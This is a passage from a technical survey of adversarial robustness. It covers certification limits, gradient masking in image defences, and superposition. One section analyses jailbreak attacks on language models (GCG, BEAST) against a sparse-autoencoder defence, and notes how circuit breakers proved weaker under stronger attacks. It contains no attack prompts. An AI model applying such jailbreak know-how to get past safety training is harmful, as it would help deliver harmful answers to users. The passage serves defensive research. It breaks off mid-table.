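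Changing the noise distribution doesn't remove the factor. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise distributions the largest certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that noise that protects every possible base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows as $\sqrt d$ in almost every pixel, so it eventually overwhelms the image.

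These theorems hold $\sigma$ fixed or allow the worst possible base classifier, and the limits can be less severe for real photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under more noise, since neighbouring pixels carry similar information. If $\sigma$ can double whenever the side length doubles, $R$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ and the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays constant. Another way to avoid these limits is to use more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method that also samples from a second noise distribution and can certify $\ell_2$ radii that grow as $\sqrt d$.

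### How many parameters smoothness requires

One possible reason ordinary training doesn't find smooth networks is that the networks are too small. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a network can be large enough to fit its training data but too small to fit it smoothly. Fitting $n$ data points takes roughly $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem takes roughly $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

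The theorem concerns models with $p$ parameters and labels $y$ between −1 and 1. It makes three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
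- The labels contain noise. Their variance for a given input, averaged over inputs, is $\tau^2>0$.

With high probability, every model in the class whose mean squared training error is below $\tau^2-a$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{a}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. Such a model has fitted part of the noise.

The proof starts with one fixed function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of ±1. Because $f$ is close to its average on most inputs, at least one of the two label values has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$ under $f$. About half of the $n$ points have that value as their label, so the chance that $f$ fits them all is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class of $N$ functions therefore contains a good fit with probability at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters behaves like a class with $\log N\approx p$, so a fit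 is unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The rate is essentially the best possible, since a function with a smooth bump at each training point fits all the training data with $n(d+1)$ parameters. A smooth fit requires $nd$ parameters, but having that many doesn't ensure that training finds one or that it generalises. The bump function, for example, memorises the data and may be useless on new images. A large Lipschitz constant also doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, because the steepest point may lie far from any real image.

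*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) later proved a version of the theorem for inputs that don't satisfy isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and gives an explicit constant, which includes a factor of $1/2^9$. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the theorem with that factor guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters, even under favourable assumptions. The theorem therefore describes how the required model size scales, but the actual thresholds are guesswork.

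Bubeck and Sellke made such a guess and called it highly speculative. They replaced $d$ with a smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. For MNIST, effective dimensions between 15 and 150 give a threshold of $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around $2\times10^5$ parameters and reached 95% at about $3\times10^6$. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted a threshold of $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, at least ten times more than the robust networks of the time had. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put the threshold near $6\times10^8$, a size those networks had already reached.

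Newer evidence confirms that network size helps. Hu and colleagues made their networks four times as wide, which multiplies the number of weights by 16, while keeping the Lipschitz constant at 1 and the depth at 32 layers. On 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at a budget of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

Other results suggest that the number of parameters is not the main obstacle. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters reduced LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Prach and Lampert, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), found that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit their training images very robustly. They lack robustness on new images, which seems to depend mainly on the amount of training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measured gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling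 of the CIFAR-10 training set.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard doesn't fit the simple rule either. It trained on 300 million synthetic images, so the rule would require 3 billion parameters even if the effective dimension were only 10. The largest network in the scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues had 316 million. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to a model that has fitted some of the noise in its labels. A network trained on that much data probably hasn't done so. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping, the remedy for robust overfitting, as another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

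### Certified and empirical accuracy at the same budget

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both kinds of accuracy on the same networks. They first trained a seven-layer network adversarially. They then trained a second network of the same design to imitate the first one's outputs, with an extra loss term that kept the range of possible outputs narrow. They computed that range by passing an upper and a lower limit for every pixel value through the layers. They checked both networks with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the label. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for $\ell_\infty$ budgets.

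| Training | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| For certification | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| For certification | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the network trained for certification at 8/255, true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. No future attack can lower the upper figure, which comes from AutoAttack, by more than 0.85 points. The vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed therefore make up at most 0.85% of the total. It may miss more on other networks, because this one was trained to be easy to analyse.

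The adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.99%. The lower figure is 0% because the verifier proved nothing about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and Melis and colleagues assumed the rest were equally hard. It doesn't show that every image has an adversarial example. The gap between the two figures could come from undiscovered adversarial examples or from the difficulty of verifying a robust network.

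The gap is even wider when one network's certified accuracy is compared with another's accuracy under attack. The best certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the unquestioned state of the art at this budget. The top network on RobustBench scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, 33 points above SortNet's certified accuracy.

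The seven-layer adversarially trained network scores 32 points below the same leaderboard entry, and both of those figures come from AutoAttack. Network size and training data can therefore produce a gap this large without any certificate, so the 33 points should not be read as robustness that a better attack will remove. In the controlled comparison at 8/255, training for certification lowered accuracy under attack by 5 points and accuracy on clean images by 20 points.

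## How changes of representation alter the attacker's gradient

Many defences change how a network represents its input. They round the pixel values, switch off some neurons or pass a layer's activations through an extra module. Few of these defences come with a proof of robustness, so researchers judge them by how often attacks succeed. But changing the representation alters the gradient that most attacks follow, which can make attacks succeed less often without making the network more robust.

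### The gradient through a changed layer

Split a network at one layer. Let $h=\varphi(x)$ be the layer's activations and $\ell(h)$ the loss as a function of them. The chain rule gives the input gradient as

$$\nabla_x L=J_\varphi(x)^\top\,\nabla_h \ell ,$$

where the Jacobian $J_\varphi$ is the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel value. Now insert an operator $\Phi$ after the layer, so that the later layers receive $\hat h=\Phi(h)$. The gradient gains a factor:

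$$\nabla_x L=J_\varphi(x)^\top\,J_\Phi(h)^\top\,\nabla_{\hat h}\,\ell .$$

The new factor $J_\Phi$ describes how $\Phi$ responds to an infinitely small change. The prediction under attack depends on the finite change $\Phi(h+\Delta)-\Phi(h)$, which can be very different. An operator can therefore have three effects:

- **Removal.** The later layers no longer respond enough to any perturbation within the budget to change the label. Only this effect makes the network robust.
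- **Weakening.** The operator shrinks the gradient, or concentrates it in a few directions. The adversarial examples remain.
- **Misdirection.** The gradient points away from adversarial examples that still exist.

A classifier with one input $u$ shows how little we can learn from the slope. Its score is $0.2+3u$, and it is correct when the score is positive. The original input is $u=0$, and the attacker can change it to any value between −0.1 and 0.1.

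| Change to the classifier | Slope at $u=0$ | Lowest score within the budget | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −0.1 | No |
| Delete the term $3u$ | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Multiply the score by 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.0001 | No |
| Round $3u$ to the nearest 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | No |
| Add a ripple, $-0.01\sin(1000u)$ | −7 | −0.11 | No |

Deleting the term and rounding it both give a slope of zero, but only deletion protects the classifier. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01 but reverses the slope, so a gradient attack moves in the wrong direction.

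### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, which Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros before the first layer. The row records how many thresholds the value has passed. In the ten-level example in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), 0.33 becomes 1110000000. According to Athalye and colleagues, the encoding was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

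The encoding removes perturbations that cross no threshold but magnifies those that do. With ten levels, the thresholds lie 0.1 apart, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each value by about 0.031 either way. If pixel values are evenly spread, the attacker can push about 63% of them across a threshold. Each crossing shifts the encoded value by a full level, or 0.1 on the original scale, which is at least three times the change the attacker made.

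No gradient passes through the encoding's thresholds, so an ordinary white-box attack has none to follow. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* recounts that Buckman and colleagues found the encoding combined with adversarial training more robust than PGD training alone. The combined model kept 80% accuracy under a white-box iterative attack, but examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy to 67%. The white-box attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples.

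Athalye and colleagues then attacked the model through a differentiable approximation of the encoding. The encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over a standard network, and an adversarially trained model was less robust with the encoding than without it.

### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all activation replaces the ReLU. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k=2$, a layer with outputs $(5.0,\,4.0,\,3.9,\,1.0)$ passes on $(5.0,\,4.0,\,0,\,0)$. If an attacker lowers the second output by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the layer passes on $(5.0,\,0,\,4.0,\,0)$. The outputs move a distance of 0.14, but what the layer passes on moves 5.7, forty times as far. The Jacobian at the starting point does not reveal this jump, because its derivatives with respect to the third output are zero.

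These jumps are deliberate. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) explains that a slight change in an early layer can radically reorganise the activations in later ones, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. It reports better robustness across architectures and training methods. But a layer that turns small changes into large ones makes the network more sensitive, so there is no reason to expect it to remove adversarial examples.

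Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) because it took gradient masking to an extreme, and they showed that it was vulnerable to white-box attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they ran PGD for 400 steps and used averaging to estimate the gradient better. Averaging over nearby points smooths out the jumps and recovers the slope over a finite distance.

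A later defence that classifies images from several resolutions at once had a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the defence's loss surface and found it full of spikes, most of them caused by random preprocessing. Holding the random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, but it still had a local minimum that could trap an attack.

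### Blocking small variations in trained networks

*MeanSparse* starts from a network that adversarial training has already made robust. Before each activation function, it inserts an operator that blocks small variations around a channel's average:

$$\Phi(a)=\begin{cases}\mu, & |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is one activation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and $\alpha$ is a constant shared by all channels. The reasoning is that values near the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

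Inside the blocked band, this operator removes both perturbations and the gradient. If an activation sits at its mean and an attack shifts it by less than $\alpha\sigma$, the later layers receive the same value as before. However, a tiny push can make an activation just outside the band jump by $\alpha\sigma$. The operator could therefore raise or lower robustness, and only an attack that bypasses the blocked gradient can show which. As the opening section reported, such an attack erased the 1.57-point gain on the leading CIFAR-10 network. Almost all of the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

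### Adding input dimensions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, did the opposite and gave the network more inputs, by inserting rows and columns of constant pixels between the real ones. With an expansion factor of 5, a 32-by-32 image grows to 160 by 160, and 24 of every 25 pixels are constant. A ResNet-18 trained on such images reached 95.63% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.47% on the originals. When an attacker could also change the added pixels, the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

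Bai and colleagues then reset the added pixels in the attacked images to their constant value and classified the images again. Accuracy returned to 88.11% for PGD and 86.25% for AutoAttack. They concluded that the vulnerability lay almost entirely in the added dimensions, where training had left steep walls in the loss, and that these walls were a tradeoff for higher accuracy.

There is good evidence that the loss is steep along the added pixels. Training never varied these pixels, so nothing discouraged the network from responding strongly to them. But the ordinary network's accuracy under AutoAttack was already only 0.01%, so the experiment can't show that higher accuracy reduced robustness.

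The recovery also doesn't show that the real pixels are safe, because the attacker ignored the reset and followed gradients computed on images whose added pixels were already wrong. An adaptive attacker would include the reset in the chain rule. The reset's Jacobian is 1 for real pixels and 0 for added ones, so the attack would search only over the real pixels, with the added ones at their proper values. Bai and colleagues say they meant the reset as a geometric probe, not an undefeatable defence.

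In the paper's own tests, a basic ten-step attack called BIM left 60.02% accuracy after the reset, far below the AutoAttack figure, so the true robust accuracy can't exceed 60.02%. With an expansion factor of 2, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 0.00% after the reset, so perturbing the real pixels alone was enough to fool that network. The paper attributes this to how the first layer's sampling lines up with the grid of added pixels.

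### Superposition and interference

The defences above change a representation from outside. According to a newer account, the way networks form representations causes adversarial examples.

Researchers in interpretability often assume that a network stores a feature, such as the presence of stripes, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more than $n$ features by letting the directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and found that their small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as the number of features per dimension rose. The researchers hesitated to say how much this mattered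 in practical networks.

Overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has direction $f_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, a later layer that reads feature $j$ receives

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,f_i^\top f_j .$$

An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the effects of their overlaps with the target add up. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker shifts each by 0.1, the target changes by $100\times0.1\times0.1=1$. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation for pixels rather than for features inside a network.

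*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that superposition, the overlap of features in a network's representation, could explain most of what researchers have observed about adversarial examples. In this account, perturbations look like noise because they combine many unrelated features, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because reducing the overlap leaves room for fewer features.

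#### A model small enough to solve

In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in a network whose features they knew. The input is a list of numbers divided into groups, one per class, and the correct label is the group with the largest sum. A linear layer compresses the list into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a second layer turns the result into scores. Because the rule determines the correct label, they could distinguish an adversarial example from a change that alters the correct label.

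A simple example of interference has four classes in two dimensions, with one number $x_i$ for each class $i$. Let the class directions be $v_1=(1,0)$, $v_2=(0,1)$, $v_3=(-1,0)$ and $v_4=(0,-1)$. The scores for the first two classes are then $x_1-x_3$ and $x_2-x_4$.

| Input | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.00,\,0.90,\,0.10,\,0.10)$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
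| $(0.97,\,0.93,\,0.13,\,0.07)$ | 0.84 | 0.86 | 2 | 1 |

Half of the shift comes from $x_3$ and $x_4$, which do not affect whether class 1 or class 2 is larger. If each class had its own dimension, the attacker could change the prediction only by making $x_2$ larger than $x_1$, and the new prediction would be correct.

Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best perturbation for moving an input from class $a$ to class $b$ is proportional to

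$$W^\top(v_b-v_a),$$

where $W$ is the compressing matrix. This is the chain rule again, with $W$ as the layer's Jacobian and $v_b-v_a$ as the gradient at the layer. Perturbations found by PGD matched the formula closely, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97. That match alone says little about superposition, because PGD follows the gradient and the formula is the gradient of a difference between two scores. It would hold in a linear network without any overlap.

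Their controlled experiments are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, uncorrelated inputs and an attack budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 100% for two classes, 62.9% for six and 24.9% for eight. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

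The model also predicts when attacks transfer. Rotating all the feature directions together does not change their overlaps, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which influences how training arranges the features. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and 18% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all classes, the arrangements were nearly the same and 94% transferred.

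Superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples in this setting, but it isn't necessary. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked a network that had learned to do modular addition with orthogonal sine and cosine features. Small perturbations at the frequencies the network used still produced wrong answers.

#### Evidence from larger networks

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on photographs by passing the final representation of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 through a bottleneck of 10, 5, 3 or 2 dimensions. As the bottleneck narrowed, robust accuracy fell as a share of clean accuracy, and attacks transferred better between networks. But clean accuracy also fell, from 81% to 54%, so part of the extra vulnerability may reflect less certain predictions.

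The bottleneck is also artificial. The transformer's own representation has 512 dimensions, ample room for ten classes, yet ordinary image classifiers are highly vulnerable. If superposition causes this vulnerability, the interference must involve other, unlabelled features, probably in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

Gorton and Lewis tested the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. But vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features in an ordinary network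 was about twice that in a robust one.

The experiments with ResNet-18 on ImageNet could vary only robustness, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a network of that size. Superposition could not be measured directly either, so the experiments used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of many and then rebuild the activations from those features. The activations should be harder to rebuild if the layer holds more overlapping features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on networks with stronger adversarial training, as the hypothesis predicts.

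The smaller errors have a plausible explanation besides superposition, though Gorton and Lewis could think of none. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint detail, so its activations may vary in fewer ways and be easier for any method to compress. The result supports the superposition account but does not rule out this alternative.

### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

If attacks work by combining many slight activations, a sparse autoencoder placed inside the network might filter out those activations. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tried this in language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a model to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse. Text has no $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ budget, so they report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model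 answers.

They inserted an existing autoencoder into one middle layer of each of six models and left the model's weights unchanged. The later layers then received the rebuilt activations

$$\hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}})+b_{\mathrm{dec}},\qquad J_\Phi=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,D\,W_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for each inactive one. The gradient passes only through the active features. A slight push on an inactive feature disappears, which may be true removal, but the gradient also contains no trace of what would happen if a larger push switched that feature on.

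The median success rate of GCG, a gradient-based attack, fell from 55.0% to 19.05% across the six models. For BEAST, which uses no gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. In LLaMA 8B, the average cosine similarity between the attacker's successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80. The final attack loss, which GCG tries to lower, rose by 31%.

Saiyed and colleagues describe the autoencoder as a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. They deny that it masks gradients, because the attacker has full access to them. But full access does not rule out masking. The logit pairing defences were also fully differentiable, and their apparent robustness collapsed under longer searches.

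#### Results for each model

The results for each model are mixed. In the table, a direct attack is optimised against the model it is tested on, and a transferred attack is optimised against the version without the autoencoder. All success rates are for GCG.

| Model | Original: plain request | Original: direct attack | Autoencoder: plain request | Autoencoder: transferred attack | Autoencoder: direct attack |
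|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| LLaMA 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

The medians of the two direct-attack columns are 53.2% and 20.0%, slightly different from the headline figures. On both LLaMA models with the autoencoder, the direct attack succeeded less often than the transferred attack, and even less often than a plain harmful request with no attack. When transferred attacks outperform direct ones, it is a standard warning sign of gradient masking. An attacker would use whichever option worked best. If we take the highest rate for each model, the median falls from 53.2% to 25.0%, which is still a large reduction.

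But the autoencoder also cut the median success rate of plain requests from 25.6% to 13.1%. These requests involved no attack, so neither masking nor the removal of adversarial directions can explain the drop. The modified models may refuse more often, or give poorer answers that the judge doesn't count as harmful.

#### The gradient-free result

The fall in BEAST's success rate is the best evidence against gradient masking, because BEAST doesn't use gradients and so a misleading gradient can't affect it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because BEAST did no better than a plain request on five of the six original models, so it was hardly working as an attack. When Saiyed and colleagues added the autoencoder, BEAST's median success rate roughly halved, as did the median for plain requests.

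For LLaMA 8B, however, BEAST's success rose from 12.4% to 17.0%, while GCG's fell from 49.5% to 14.2%. The defence hampered only the gradient-based attack, which is consistent with gradient masking. With about 218 requests per test, the rise in BEAST's success is small enough to be chance, but it does not support the claim that the autoencoder made this model harder to attack. LLaMA 8B is also the model in which the cosine rose from 0.50 to 0.80.

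#### Sparsity, depth and the choice of judge

Attacks succeeded less often when fewer features were active. In Gemma 9B, the success rate was 0.9% with about 11 active features and 21.2% with about 310. The rate was also lower when the autoencoder was at layer 5 (0.9%) than at layer 35 (51.4%).

These tests used transferred attacks, which were optimised against the model without the autoencoder. They show that a larger change to the model makes more of the old attacks fail, but they can't show how well the changed model would withstand attacks optimised against it. At layer 5, the transferred attacks succeeded less often than plain requests, which succeeded 12.2% of the time.

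Saiyed and colleagues also lengthened the GCG search from 500 to 1,500 steps on 50 requests. Attacks optimised through the autoencoder in LLaMA 8B then succeeded against the original model 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the attacks were still far from their best when the shorter search stopped. For the longer search, they again report only transferred attacks and do not give the success rate of the direct attack on the model with the autoencoder.

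Two parts of the bottleneck explanation also look doubtful. The first is that attack texts activate a shared set of features. Saiyed and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.36 between one attack and another and only 0.09 between attacks and random texts, but random texts overlap with one another almost as much as attacks do, at 0.33. The second is that the gradient concentrates into fewer directions. Its effective rank, a measure of how many directions it spans, fell from 1.88 to 1.72 in LLaMA 8B but only from 1.85 to 1.84 in Gemma 9B, although successive gradients became more alike in Gemma too, and its loss rose by 62%.

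The results also depend on the method used to judge harm. For a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate was 23.2% without the autoencoder and 16.0% with it according to one automatic classifier, and 44.8% and 41.4% according to a second. A simple check for refusal phrases gave 96.0% and 96.9%, which suggests the autoencoder provided no protection.

By some measures, the autoencoder clearly makes these models less likely to give harmful answers. But the experiments don't establish that it removes the attacks that would otherwise work, and the LLaMA results suggest that at least part of the effect comes from the attacker's search failing to find them.

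Other defences for language models raise the same question. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, fine-tune a model to misdirect an attacker's search into deceptive local minima. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes circuit breakers as turning a model's representations of unwanted requests at right angles to their original directions. Circuit breakers likewise looked strong at first but proved weaker when other researchers attacked them with better methods.

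### Why similar gradients prove little

Saiyed and colleagues treat more similar gradients as a sign that the attack has stagnated, and the harder target in their study had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Zou and colleagues argued the opposite, that dissimilar gradients were one reason PGD failed against their reinforcement-trained classifier. Its cosine similarity was about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the supervised network, which was easier to attack.

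Both explanations could be right in their own setting, because the cosine depends on how the attack moves as well as on the surface. Gradients stay similar when an attack climbs a long, straight slope, but also when it has stalled and keeps measuring the slope at almost the same input. They differ when the surface is rugged, but also when PGD has reached a peak and steps back and forth across it, which can happen in a successful attack.

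Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compares two small networks adversarially trained to classify pictures of clothing, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. In attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average cosine similarity between gradients at the first step was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second, but their robust accuracies were nearly the same, at 72.98% and 75.26%. At a budget of 0.2, the second network, whose gradients were less stable, was far more robust, with 68.24% accuracy against 8.35%. Durgule concludes that gradient similarity describes the attacker's search and does not measure robustness. The study covers one small architecture and one dataset, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule.

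### Measurements that could separate the explanations

A better measure compares the local gradient with a direction that actually raises the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* uses the cosine between the perturbations from FGSM and from ten steps of PGD. A low cosine suggests that the gradient at the image is a poor predictor of the loss farther away. This measure relies on PGD, so a defence that makes PGD fail also makes the comparison unreliable.

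An experiment could instead change the gradient and leave the defended model alone. The attacker would run the model with the operator $\Phi$ in place but replace $J_\Phi$ with something else when computing the gradient. For a sparse autoencoder the natural substitute is the identity matrix, because the autoencoder is meant to return roughly the activations it received. The three effects predict different outcomes:

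| Attack on the defended model | If $\Phi$ removes adversarial directions | If $\Phi$ weakens the gradient | If $\Phi$ misdirects the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, rescaled | Fails | Succeeds if only the length had shrunk | Fails |
| Substitute gradient | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Strong examples from the original model | Fail | Succeed | Succeed |

Successful attacks in this table are more informative than failed ones, because an attack can also fail when the substitute is poor or when the example works only on the original model.

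The reverse test would use the gradient through the autoencoder to attack the original model. If that attack also failed, the gradient would be the problem. The transfer results come close to this test. In LLaMA 70B, attacks optimised through the autoencoder succeeded against the original model 42.7% of the time, almost as often as direct attacks (43.1%). The search evidently found effective text, which supports removal as the explanation. In Gemma 9B, the transferred attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time and direct attacks 77.3%, which suggests that the autoencoder made the search less effective.

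## Explanations that blame the data or the number of dimensions

The landscape argument's second premise is that ordinary training leaves the loss steep or sharply curved in some directions, but the argument doesn't explain why. Rival accounts start from patterns in the data, the number of input dimensions, or where the decision boundary lies relative to the images. If one of them is right, steepness may be a symptom, and flattening the loss may reduce accuracy or work only up to a point.

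### Fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two labels, $y=\pm1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

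$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour ears over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

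Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences for data from two normal distributions with means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the coordinates are independent, each gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, so even a coordinate with a small mean gets a large weight if its variance is small enough.

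Suppose the first coordinate averages $\pm1$ with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. For small budgets, and in a slightly relaxed version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against $\ell_2$ attacks replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

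where $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. The last row of the table uses $\lambda=10$ for illustration.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | 1 and 0 | 84% | 79% |
| Most accurate | 1 and 40 | 99% | 9% |
| Trained against attacks | 0.84 and 0.85 | 86% | 79% |

The second coordinate is the better predictor, but the attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.2. A classifier that uses it fully has a steep score because a steep score fits the data better, and flattening it lowers clean accuracy by 13 points.

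### Two experiments with altered training sets

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, picked a second image at random. They altered the second image by gradient descent until its activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of the first, then gave it the first image's label. Because the starting image was random, any features in it that the network didn't use carried no information about the label. They made a control set the same way with an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples.

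| Training | Clean accuracy | $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

With only the images changed, ordinary training produced a fairly robust network. Masking is unlikely to explain this, since accuracy at the smaller budget levelled off at about 48% in attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The architecture, optimiser and loss therefore can't be enough to make a network vulnerable on every dataset.

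The second experiment, by contrast, left only fragile features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures, until an ordinary network assigned it a chosen wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class. In one version the class was random, and in the other it was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". The pictures looked unchanged to a person, so the new labels seemed wrong. New networks trained on these sets still did well on normal test images with their true labels.

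| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine grouped classes |
|---|---|---|
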